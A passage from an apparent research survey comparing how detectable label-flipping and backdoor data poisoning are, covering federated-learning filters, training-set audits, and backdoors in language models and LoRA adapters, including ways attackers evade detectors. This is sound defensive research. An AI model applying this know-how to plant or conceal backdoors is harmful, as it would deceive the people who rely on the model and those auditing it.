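Research on backdoors planted during pre-training also suggests that they work through many layers. Lasnier and colleagues studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The models recognised the phrase between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. Three to six of the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German text. The backdoor had largely reused existing parts, so a defender who looks for a separate component may find none.

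*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the rest of the backdoor signal's path through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the signal travelled in directions that tests for "French" did not detect, and the last layer's MLP turned it into French words. Across studies, however, depth is not a reliable guide to where a backdoor sits. *Plato's Form* (2026), which presents a method for removing backdoors, found a signal that strengthened with depth and rose sharply at one layer.

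In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch much like Lelle's in the same family of language-switching models. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Some features in the attention and MLP outputs identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but deleting them rarely stopped the model from switching languages. Deleting certain features in the residual stream did stop it. A detector can use a part of the model that reveals the trigger even if removing that part would not repair the model.

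### Does concentration hide a backdoor?

Zhuang and colleagues found that filters comparing whole updates mostly accepted backdoors confined to a few critical layers, but mostly rejected ordinary backdoors. Concentrating a backdoor in a few layers can therefore hide it, but the attackers in that study controlled the weights their clients sent.

An attacker who can only poison data can choose the trigger and the labels but cannot restrict which layers change. Training passes the output error back through every trainable layer and updates each one according to its own gradient. Lelle's adapters came from ordinary training on poisoned data, and every kind of matrix grew. The publisher of an adapter has more control, because whoever runs the training also decides which matrices it can change.

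Label flipping is concentrated too. According to the error formula, it directly affects the output neurons of the source and target classes. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, those two neurons have 1,026 of about 11 million parameters, or roughly one in 11,000. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) reports that their gradients separate attackers from honest clients better than the whole update or even the whole output layer does. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer explain that attackers and honest clients have the same objectives for all the other neurons, so including those neurons makes the difference between the two groups harder to see.

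Concentration in a few layers therefore can't alone explain why backdoors would be harder to detect. Against label flipping, the defender has the advantage of knowing from the formula to check the output layer in any network, and only has to find the pair of classes. A backdoor also has to affect the output layer, but its path through the earlier layers varies with the model and the training.

### Inspecting one layer at a time

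A server that does not know where to look can search for the layers in which clients disagree. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, compute for each layer

disagreement = average over all pairs of clients of (1 − cosine similarity of their updates in that layer)

The defense keeps the five layers where clients disagree most, groups the clients by those layers alone, and provisionally treats the largest group as trusted. Honest clients with unusual data also disagree, so a second stage uses scores from earlier rounds to clear some suspects and remove some trusted clients.

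The FedSurrogate experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and four image datasets with classes spread unevenly over the clients. FedSurrogate caught 98.8–100% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 1.1–9.1% of honest ones. FLAME, an earlier defence that also groups clients but does not select layers, caught about as many malicious clients but wrongly flagged 31–32% of honest ones. None of the three attacks tested was confined to chosen layers, so the experiments do not cover the case where layer-by-layer inspection seems most necessary.

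Deciding in advance which layer to inspect is riskier. FedGrad, which inspects only the final layer, caught every malicious client in an ordinary backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 71.5% of honest ones. Against a stealthier attack, it caught 1% of malicious clients and flagged 98% of honest ones.

Uneven growth can itself reveal a backdoor in a finished adapter. The gate and up matrices are already the largest in Lelle's clean adapters, and they grow most under poisoning, so the spread of norms across the 196 matrices widens. That spread separated the 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones with an AUC of 1, but the gap between the groups was only about 1%, and the same measure failed on a 7-billion-parameter model.

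Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked at the shape of the corrections as well as their size. Any rank-16 correction is a sum of at most 16 independent components, whose strengths are its singular values. The detector computes five features for each of the four attention matrices in one layer:

- the largest singular value
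- the overall norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are similar in size
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

The largest component's share ranges from 6.25%, when all 16 components are equally strong, to 100%, when only one is nonzero, while the entropy falls from log 16 ≈ 2.77 to 0. The researchers expected backdoors to concentrate an adapter's strength in fewer components, because a rule linking one trigger to one response is simple. A logistic regression combines the 20 features into a score.

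A separate detector was trained for each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The clean adapters covered tasks such as following instructions, arithmetic and coding. The poisoned ones used either a rare token or a short phrase as the trigger, at poison rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. None of the detectors made a mistake on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per model. But with only 50 clean adapters per test, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would be a lot for a hub where few adapters are malicious.

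The adapters were also unusually easy to search, because each changed only the attention matrices of layer 21 and the detector examined exactly those. When the researchers moved the adapter from layer 21 to layer 9, a combined measure of separability, scaled from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 to 0.07. Searching an adapter like Lelle's is a different problem, because it trains every layer and changes most in the MLPs. The informative features also differ. In Lelle's study, norms worked best, and measures of how far one component dominates scored an AUC of only 0.52–0.64. For Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the norm was the weakest feature. Perhaps a backdoor confined to four matrices has to distort their structure, while one with 196 matrices available can spread its changes across them.

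Petrowitsch and colleagues examine every layer instead of choosing one. They subtract the public base model's weights from the suspect model's, extract the strongest directions of change in each layer, and translate those into words. In backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, their best method listed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Scoring the method required knowing the word beforehand, but a real auditor would have to recognise it in the lists. Some attempts to evade detection defeated the weight comparison, others defeated comparisons of activations or outputs, and no method withstood them all.

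## What do direct comparisons of the two attacks show?

A fair comparison of label flipping and backdoor poisoning would use the same data, model, detector and number of poisoned examples for both. Several studies used the same data, model and detector, but very few poisoned the same number of examples. According to the error formula, the number of false labels alone could explain much of any difference between the attacks.

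### Accuracy on clean test images

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* is the only study here that gave both attacks exactly the same number of images. The researchers drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (a harder set of clothing pictures in the same format). They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. In the label-flipping runs, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. In the backdoor runs, they put a small white square in the corner of randomly chosen images and relabelled them all as class 0.

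The comparison used three simple kinds of classifier. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) score an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, while a random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table shows the results at the highest poisoning rate, 1,600 poisoned images.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Points lost to flipped labels | Points lost to the backdoor | Backdoor success |
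|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

For the two linear models, the usual claim that backdoor poisoning is harder to detect than label flipping holds even when both attacks use the same amount of poison, including at the lowest rate. On MNIST, 400 flipped labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.4 points. With 400 triggered images, its accuracy rose by 0.05 points, or one test image, and the backdoor still worked 98.6% of the time.

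Neither attack lowered the random forest's accuracy by more than 0.75 points, and with 2,000 test images and a single random seed, differences that small may be chance. Random flips probably do little harm here because a vote among many trees can outweigh the false labels. Even at the highest flip rate, about four fifths of the images of any digit keep the right label, and the false labels are spread over nine other classes. A defender who relied on test accuracy would have missed both attacks on this model.

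The table also makes detection look easier than it is, because in practice the defender has no clean copy of the model to compare with. Logistic regression trained with 1,600 flipped digits scored 83.0%, and the clean linear SVM scored 84.0%. Someone who saw only the 83.0% would have little reason to suspect poisoning. Breaking the results down by class exposes an attack that relabels dogs as cats, but it helps less against random flips because they damage all the classes.

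An attack on one source class couldn't have used this much poison, because each class has only about 800 of the 8,000 training images. Flipping every label in one class would give a poison rate of about 10%.

### Filters that compare updates

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer ran both attacks against their own defence, FL-Defender, and several older ones. FL-Defender works on the last layer of each client's update:

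1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's last-layer gradients and every other client's.
2. It compresses each client's list of similarities to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
3. It takes the median of these pairs as the centre, measures how closely each client's pair points in the same direction, and adds the result to a running total for that client.
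4. It subtracts the first quartile of the totals from every total, sets negative values to zero, and uses what remains to weight the clients' updates.

The defence's last step discards about a quarter of the clients in every round, whether or not any are malicious. With 20 clients, it discards five, so it removes at least one honest client even when it catches all four attackers. Its false positive rate is therefore not meaningful, and the researchers judged the defence by the final model's accuracy and attack success rate.

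In the label-flipping tests, up to four of the 20 clients relabelled their CIFAR-10 dog images as cats. With four attackers and data spread evenly over the clients, the model trained with plain averaging mistook 33.6% of test dogs for cats. FL-Defender reduced this to 15.0%. That is nearly all of the attack's effect, because dogs and cats look alike and the figure without an attack was 15.6% under plain averaging and 13.1% under FL-Defender. On unevenly spread data, FL-Defender cut the attack's success rate from 29.6% to 16.6%, compared with 11.8% with no attack. On film reviews, where the attackers relabelled positive reviews as negative, it cut the success rate from 54.0% to 13.6%.

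A poor filter can make an attack more successful than it would be with no filter. Multi-Krum, an older method that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, raised the success rate of label flipping on the uneven CIFAR-10 data to 51.5%. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer attribute this to its use of all layers, which led it to reject many honest updates and accept many poisoned ones.

For the backdoor, the attackers put a white square on pictures of cars and labelled them as planes. When the CIFAR-10 data was spread evenly across clients, FL-Defender kept the model close to an unattacked one, while the other defences failed. When the data was spread unevenly, every defence did poorly, though FL-Defender did best. On unevenly spread MNIST data, tested with a far smaller network, both FL-Defender and FoolsGold, a method that penalises clients whose updates are too similar, stopped the backdoor.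 The other defences let it succeed almost every time.

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the researchers ran both attacks. FL-Defender worked against both when the data was even, but only against label flipping when it was uneven. Plots of 20 individual updates showed the same pattern. With even data, the features FL-Defender uses separated poisoned updates from honest ones for both attacks. With uneven data, they still separated label flippers clearly, but backdoor attackers were hard to tell from honest clients. The researchers judged the separation by eye and gave no AUC.

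This result is hard to interpret because the two attacks also used different classes and possibly different amounts of poison. The backdoor attack used cars and planes, which a clean model is less likely to confuse than the dogs and cats used for label flipping. On the even data, four attackers hold about 1,000 dogs between them and flip every one, but the paper does not give the number of cars they marked. If they marked every car, the counts were about equal and the attackers had no unmarked cars left to train on. The researchers expected a backdoor to leave a fainter trace mainly because the attacker also learns from clean examples of the source class, and that reason would not apply in this case.

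### Nine detectors on one dataset

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and moderately uneven data. They tested seven existing detectors and two of their own against label flipping and several backdoor attacks. They measured detection accuracy, the share of clients that a detector classifies correctly, averaged over rounds. A detector that never flagged anyone would score 70%.

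Label flipping was no easier to detect than two backdoor attacks from 2020, DBA and Scaling, but somewhat easier than two later ones, Neurotoxin and the irreversible backdoor. The seven existing detectors averaged 86% accuracy against label flipping, 86% against DBA, 87% against Scaling, 82% against Neurotoxin and 76% against the irreversible backdoor. One of the seven, FLDetector, scored 68% against the irreversible backdoor, which is lower than it would have scored by flagging nobody.

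The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of attack. DeepSight, which examines the output layer and estimates how varied each client's data is, classified every client correctly under label flipping but only 88% under each of the older backdoors. In BackdoorIndicator, the server plants its own task in the global model and checks how well each client's model still performs it after local training. This method classified 76% of clients correctly under label flipping and 100% under DBA. Its designers built it to find backdoors, so its lower accuracy under label flipping is weak evidence of which attack leaves the clearer trace in a client's model.

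The averages above leave out the two detectors that Dou and colleagues designed, both of which score each client's model by its loss on artificial data. The paper reports 96% accuracy against label flipping for one of them, but describes that detector as flagging half the clients in every round. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it would wrongly flag at least 20, so its accuracy could not exceed 80%. The paper's false positive and false negative rates for backdoors also match its accuracy figures only if the two columns are swapped. The results for existing detectors may be sound, but the paper should be read cautiously.

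Dou and colleagues do not report how many examples each attack poisoned. In the DBA and Scaling attacks, the malicious clients also enlarged their updates before sending them, and a detector could pick up this enlargement without detecting the triggers. These backdoors might have been harder to detect than label flipping if the attackers had only poisoned data.

### Detection from the clients' behaviour

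A server that holds some clean test data can run each client's model instead of comparing parameters. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* does this with 100 test images per class, or 1,000 for MNIST. For every pair of images, the server measures how differently a client's model responds to the two, using the cosine distance between its outputs. This gives about half a million distances per client, which together describe how the model groups and separates the images. The server then compares clients by

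dissimilarity = 1 − correlation between their lists of distances

A client is suspicious if it lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. The detector normally flags a client when its neighbours' regions are more than 1.5 times as dense as its own. It then removes the flagged clients and repeats the calculation, because several attackers can otherwise make one another look normal.

The researchers expected label flipping to cause more obvious differences on normal data than backdoor poisoning. They tested both attacks on MNIST with ten clients, zero to four of them malicious. The label flippers relabelled 1s as 7s. The backdoor attackers added a square to a fifth of their images and labelled those images as 1s.

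The false negative rate below is the share of malicious clients that the detector missed. F1 combines missed attackers and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × attackers caught / (2 × attackers caught + false alarms + attackers missed)

| Attack and data | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, even data | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor, even data | 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 |
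| Label flipping, uneven data | 0.025 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Backdoor, uneven data | 0.02 | 0 | 0.92 |

The F1 scores seem to support the researchers' expectation, but they depend on very few errors. The label-flipping figures average five runs with a total of 10 attackers and 40 honest clients, and the backdoor figures average 15 runs with a total of 30 attackers and 120 honest clients. The detailed results imply that, on uneven data, the detector caught every attacker of both kinds. It wrongly flagged one honest client in the label-flipping runs and two in the backdoor runs, one of them in a run without attackers. The false alarm rate per honest client was therefore slightly lower in the backdoor runs.

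Since the detector caught every attacker in both attacks, the experiment cannot show which attack is harder to detect. The backdoor attackers also poisoned more of their data. They altered about a fifth of their digits, while label flipping altered only the ones, which make up about a tenth of a client's digits when data is evenly spread. The backdoor attackers also trained for ten passes over their data in each round, while honest clients trained for five, which would push the attackers' models further from the rest.

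Another test in the same paper shows that detection doesn't require a large amount of poison. The researchers chose 63 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars with unusual features, such as green paint or racing stripes, and had the attackers label them as birds. This is a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally, so the attackers changed only the labels. The detector made no errors on even or uneven data. Its F1 was lower, at 0.95 on even data and 0.96 on uneven data, when the attackers used an artificial square as the trigger and far more CIFAR-10 images.

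### Nearly equal amounts of poison

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of updates is a fine-tuning experiment in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026). It started with a small image network that already recognised ten kinds of simple sketches with about 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients, with 12,310 training sketches spread unevenly between them, fine-tuned the network for 50 rounds. They trained only the last layer, which contains 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters.

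Label flippers labelled all their circles as donuts. Backdoor attackers chose a fifth of their sketches, from any class except donuts, added a white pattern to the corner of each, and labelled them as donuts. For each number of attackers, the same clients were malicious in both experiments.

In some runs the server used a defence called FLTrust, which relies on a small set of clean data, here 1,000 sketches. In each round, the server trains the current model on this data to get an update of its own. It then gives each client a trust score:

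trust = max(0, cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's)

With FLTrust, the server rescales each client's update to the length of its own and weights it by trust score. The table shows attack success under plain averaging and the attackers' average trust score in separate runs with FLTrust, with the honest clients' average in brackets.

| Malicious clients | Flipped labels | Success | Trust | Triggers | Success | Trust |
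|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.6% | 0.234 (0.387) | 242 | 0.7% | 0.187 (0.385) |
| 3 | 888 | 12.6% | 0.227 (0.413) | 843 | 21.9% | 0.219 (0.419) |
| 5 | 296 | 0.6% | 0.285 (0.429) | 1,234 | 31.3% | 0.159 (0.429) |
| 10 | 1,381 | 97.8% | 0.230 | 2,462 | 54.7% | 0.250 |

Five attackers flipped fewer labels than three because Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients at random each time. The three attackers happened to hold 64% of all circles, and the five held only 21%. Label flipping had no effect until the attackers relabelled most of the circles, as expected if false labels have to outweigh correct ones. But backdoor success grew with every increase in the number of triggers.

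With three attackers, the two attacks altered almost the same number of sketches, about a fifth of the attackers' data. The attackers' trust scores were also almost the same, 0.227 for label flipping and 0.219 for the backdoor, while honest clients averaged about 0.41 to 0.42. The attackers' updates therefore differed from the server's noticeably more than honest updates did, but by almost the same amount in both attacks. The error formula predicts this for the last layer when the number of false labels is equal.

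In the same runs under plain averaging, label flipping lowered test accuracy by 1.14 points and the backdoor lowered it by 0.30. On 5,000 test images, 1.14 points is 57 images. Label flipping made the model misclassify about 60 more circles as donuts, which accounts for essentially all of the loss.

Each setting had only one run, however, and average scores do not give detection rates. FLTrust never excluded a client, because every client had a positive score in every round. It reduced the three attackers' share of the total weight from 34% to 19% for label flipping and 18% for the backdoor. Attack success fell to 0.8% and 1.8%, respectively.

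Because FLTrust blocked the backdoor, its trust scores cover only the early phase of the attack, when a backdoor should be most conspicuous. In 50 rounds, the three attackers never taught the model to react to the trigger, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the scores would have diverged once the model had learned the backdoor.

Factors other than poisoning also affect trust scores. The single label flipper altered only 31 of its roughly 1,200 sketches but still scored 0.234, far below the honest average and close to the scores of attackers who altered a fifth of their data. Its sketches were probably unusual before the attack. This matters less in the three-attacker comparison, because the same three clients carried out both attacks.

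### The results side by side

*Poison to Detect* (2025) also compares flipped labels with triggers, but there honest clients plant the poison themselves to test whether the coordinator that combines their updates is treating them honestly. Flipped labels gave the more reliable signal when the coordinator targeted only a subset of clients. This result is about which kind of poison works better as a test, not which attack a server can detect more easily, so the table below leaves it out.

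| What the defender checked | Label flipping | Backdoor | Equal amounts of poison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, MNIST, logistic regression | 7.05 points lost | 0.25 points lost | Yes, 1,600 images each |
| Test accuracy, sketches, 3 of 10 clients malicious | 1.14 points lost | 0.30 points lost | Nearly, 888 and 843 |
| FLTrust score, same sketches and clients | 0.227 | 0.219 | Nearly, 888 and 843 |
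| FL-Defender, even CIFAR-10, 4 of 20 clients malicious | Success cut from 33.6% to 15.0% | Close to a model without an attack | Backdoor count not given |
| FL-Defender, uneven CIFAR-10, 4 of 20 clients malicious | Success cut from 29.6% to 16.6% | Poor protection | Backdoor count not given |
| Behaviour on test images, uneven MNIST | All attackers caught, 2.5% of honest clients flagged | All attackers caught, 2% of honest clients flagged | No, more for the backdoor |
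| Seven existing detectors, CIFAR-10, 30 of 100 clients malicious | 86% of clients classified correctly | 76–87%, depending on the attack | Counts not given |

When the amounts of poison are equal or nearly equal, label flipping is easier to detect from test accuracy, at least in models that are sensitive to false labels. The only comparison of updates under that condition found no difference between the attacks. The other experiments used different amounts of poison for each attack, so any gap could reflect the amount of poison as well as the type of attack.

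That mixture can even make backdoors look much easier to detect than label flipping. With five malicious clients, Perifanis and Pavlidis recorded a trust score of 0.159 for the backdoor and 0.285 for label flipping, but the backdoor attackers had altered 1,234 sketches and the label flippers only 296.

The attacks can also be compared fairly at equal success rather than equal counts, since an attacker can stop once the attack works. This comparison would normally favour the backdoor, which usually needs less poison to succeed. The sketches were an exception, because when every client was malicious, 1,381 flipped labels succeeded 97.8% of the time, while 2,462 triggers succeeded only 54.7% of the time. The earlier layers were frozen, so the network could not learn to recognise the trigger better, and the attack had to rely on whatever trace of it the existing features picked up.

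## When is a backdoor the easier of the two to find?

A backdoor works only if the model learns to react to the trigger. The attacker usually wants it to learn this from few examples, so the trigger has to be a strong feature that repeats across the poisoned images. Randomly flipped labels share no such feature, so a detector that looks for repetition can find the backdoor and miss the flips. Most backdoors also involve wrong labels, so the checks that find label flipping can find them too.

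### Triggered examples are easy to learn

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine backdoor attacks and tracked the training loss. In every case the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for stronger attacks, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

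Flipped labels, by contrast, have a high loss. In the earlier example, ten dogs are labelled "cat" among 90 correctly labelled ones. Without a trigger, the model gives each of the ten a cat probability of about 0.1, which is a loss of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If the ten carry a white square that the model has learned, their cat probability is 0.95 and their loss is about 0.05. That is lower than the loss of 0.1 on a correctly labelled dog picture to which the model gives a dog probability of 0.9.

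The pattern has exceptions. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, the loss on BadNets examples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the model eventually learned the backdoor. The loss on poisoned images generally fell faster when there was more poison or a stronger trigger. Poisoned examples also produced much larger gradients than clean ones, especially early in training, as the error formula predicts for a trigger the model has not yet learned.

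Deleting the images with the lowest loss is not enough to stop a backdoor. Li and colleagues point out that some poisoned images keep a high loss, and that a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If training runs for long, many clean images reach a low loss too. Their method widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images. Early in training, it pushes an image's loss back up whenever it falls below 0.5, and only the images that the model learns fastest stay below that level. It then trains the model to unlearn the labels of the 1% of images with the lowest loss. This small sample can be enough to remove a backdoor because all the poisoned images share one trigger and one target class.

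### Spectral signatures

Written out for the images labelled "cat", the outlier method of Tran and colleagues has five steps:

1. Record each image's representation r_i in a network trained on the suspect data.
2. Subtract the average representation of the class, μ.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred representations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, ((r_i − μ) · v)².
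5. Delete the images with the highest scores. The number deleted is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender thinks possible.

The defender does the same for every other class and trains a new network on the remaining images. With an upper limit of 250 poisoned images, the method deletes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so it also removes at least 3,500 clean images.

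It works if the poisoned images lie far enough from the clean ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and Δ the difference between the average representations of poisoned and clean images. Mixing the two groups adds this much variance in the direction of Δ:

added variance = ε(1 − ε) × ‖Δ‖²

If that exceeds the natural variation among cats, the direction v points roughly towards the trigger. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost completely if

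‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% of the class poisoned, the two averages have to be about 11σ apart. With 1%, the distance rises to about 24σ. These are sufficient distances, not necessary ones, but they show why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

When the researchers added marked cars to the cat class, the largest singular value of the representations rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. They report eight attacks in detail. With 250 poisoned images, the method removed all of them in four attacks and left between 7 and 57 in the others. With 500, it left at most seven. The 57 remaining images came from the weakest backdoor, which had worked only 74% of the time. After retraining, every attack's success rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a clean model.

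When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single, more varied class of pets, the method still found every car that carried the trigger and was labelled as a pet. Scattered label errors should be much harder to find this way. If 250 images from nine other classes are labelled as cats, they differ from cats in many directions and add little variance in any one of them.

### Stability under perturbation

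Some detectors look for backdoors by distorting an input and checking whether the prediction changes. Enough distortion destroys the many cues a model uses to recognise an ordinary dog, but an image of a dog with a trigger keeps its false label as long as the trigger still works.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all of an image's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at white. The image's score is the share of these five copies that keep the original prediction. A dog with a white square that is still classified as a "cat" in all five copies scores 1, while an ordinary dog that is still classified as a "dog" in two of them scores 0.4. In a clean model, predictions became less stable for images with and without the trigger, so the stability comes from the backdoor rather than the trigger's appearance.

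On CIFAR-10, the test's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 across six attacks and averaged 0.93. STRIP, an older test that blends the input with other images, did slightly better on BadNets, at 0.99, but no better than guessing on WaNet, which warps the whole image instead of adding a patch. Guo and colleagues' proof covers a simplified model and assumes almost as many poisoned images as clean ones. In practice, the test's AUC was still above 0.95 at a poison rate of 0.4%, for triggered images that fooled the model. An attacker who also controlled the training could bring the AUC down to 0.47, but small amounts of random noise then disabled the backdoor.

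This kind of test does not work against ordinary label flipping, because the attacked inputs are normal images of dogs and contain nothing that would keep the prediction fixed.

*RPP* (2026) compares how well many detectors find poisoned images in a training set. It focuses mainly on classes of uneven size, but the figures below are for classes of equal size. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, in percent. Activation clustering splits the representations of each class into two groups and looks for a group made up of poisoned images. The Blended attack overlays a faint pattern on the whole image, and the Narcissus attack leaves all labels correct.

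| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1 / 5.6 | 91.8 / 4.9 | 59.6 / 8.8 | 12.1 / 8.5 |
| Activation clustering | 97.8 / 2.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 | 23.1 / 10.6 | 9.3 / 26.7 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 86.4 / 3.9 | 90.2 / 10.3 | 78.6 / 8.2 | 1.8 / 2.8 |
| SCALE-UP | 100.0 / 19.3 | 77.1 / 20.1 | 84.2 / 19.9 | 67.3 / 19.5 |
| ASSET | 89.9 / 17.8 | 83.1 / 16.0 | 93.0 / 11.7 | 92.1 / 4.3 |

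Simple triggers such as those of BadNets are easy to find, which supports the view that a backdoor can be more conspicuous than label flipping. But detection methods can also flag many clean images. If 1% of the images carry a BadNets trigger, only about one in seven of the images that the spectral signatures method flags is poisoned. Against Narcissus, activation clustering flags clean images more often than poisoned ones.

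### How defenders find wrong labels

A mislabelled image usually has a high loss, at least under a model that has not memorised its label. It also tends to disagree with its neighbours. For an image i, the defender finds the k images with the most similar representations and computes

disagreement = share of the k neighbours whose label differs from that of image i

A related check compares the image with the average representation of each class to see whether another class fits it better than its own. A defender can also train a model on part of the data and see where its predictions contradict the labels in the rest. Confident Learning, a standard method for cleaning datasets, does this systematically.

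Such checks also find ordinary backdoors. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 triggered and mislabelled images. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, where chance would have produced fewer than one. The clean classifier had never learned the trigger, so the wrong labels produced a high loss. A model trained on the poisoned data would have given the same images an unusually low loss.

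Flips between similar classes are the hardest to find. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, counted how many CIFAR-10 images could carry another class's label and still match at least half of their neighbours. Of the 5,000 dog images in the training set, 265 could be labelled as cats this way, but no truck could be labelled as a deer. A careless annotator is most likely to mislabel the same ambiguous dogs, so even a defender who finds a few dozen of them can't tell from the images whether anyone meant harm. A consistent pattern of errors in one direction is better evidence, but it takes many flips to produce one.

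### Backdoors made of labels alone

An attack can also be both label flipping and a backdoor. FLIP, an attack from 2023, installs a backdoor by changing only labels, and the trigger appears in none of the training images. Dey and Islam reproduced it by flipping 1,500 labels, or 3% of CIFAR-10, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger. The model then classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%, a much larger loss than backdoors usually cause.

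Dey and Islam then audited the defences against this attack. Their main finding was that the neighbour check worked much better when its representations came from a model that had not been trained on the poisoned labels. In an attack that made the model classify triggered dogs as cats, the check had an AUC of only 0.55 with the poisoned model's own representations. The AUC was 0.97 with DINOv2, a public image model trained without the dataset's labels, and 0.995 with the original network trained on correct labels, although no real defender could run that last version. The poisoned model had learned to place the mislabelled images among those of their false class, so comparing them with their neighbours no longer exposed the false labels.

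Activation clustering showed the opposite pattern. It ignores labels within a class and looks for a separate group of images. Inside the cat class, its AUC was 0.90 with the poisoned model's representations and 0.12 with DINOv2's. Dey and Islam explain that the poisoned model creates the separate group because it has learned the trigger, while DINOv2 has not.

The researchers also deleted the flagged images, retrained the model and measured how well the backdoor still worked. SPECTRE, a more robust successor to spectral signatures, used representations from the poisoned model, while the other three checks used representations from DINOv2.

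| Audit | Trucks as deer: images deleted | Attack success afterwards | Dogs as cats: images deleted | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.7% | 0 | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 51.3% |
| Confident Learning | 2,981 | 51.3% | 2,728 | 67.3% |
| Neighbour check | 2,981 | 8.6% | 2,728 | 53.6% |
| Class-average check | 2,981 | 0.2% | 2,728 | 25.7% |

The class-average check did best on both pairs. SPECTRE came close only on trucks and deer, and only by deleting a fifth of the training set. Inspecting the poisoned model's loss was the least efficient. To catch 90% of the flipped labels on trucks and deer, a defender would have to delete 14,382 clean images using loss, 11,145 using spectral signatures and 69 using the class-average check. On dogs and cats, spectral signatures and SPECTRE could not reach 90% even by deleting half of every class.

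A high AUC did not guarantee a safe model. On dogs and cats, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average check (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack success rate after its use was more than twice as high. AUC measures the whole ranking, but a defender deletes only the images at the top, and Confident Learning placed far fewer of the flipped images there.

The class-average check was also the easiest to evade. When the attacker knew which check the defender would use, the class-average check caught 1.4% of the flips on dogs and cats, while the neighbour check caught 58.5%. The experiments cover one dataset, one network and essentially one trigger. DINOv2 had been trained on similar images, and Dey and Islam doubt that the approach can be assumed to work on medical scans or satellite pictures without further tests.

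### Backdoors with correct labels

Other attackers avoid wrong labels altogether. Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class does little, because the model can recognise those images without it. Turner and colleagues found that even when they marked a quarter of the target class this way, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then altered the images slightly to make them harder to classify, though the labels still looked correct to a person. With this change, 75 images were enough to exceed 50% on half the classes.

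Searching for wrong labels would find nothing in such data. The training loss of the poisoned images was also similar to that of clean images, and often much lower. With the trigger removed, the same images had a high loss throughout training, so the model was relying on the trigger to classify them. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot make this comparison.

These attacks escape many detectors, as the figures for Narcissus show, but ASSET caught 92% of the Narcissus images and wrongly flagged only 4% of the clean ones. Correct labels also tend to make the attack less efficient, so the attacker has to poison more images, and that can show up in the finished model.

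### More poison makes a backdoor sturdier and easier to detect

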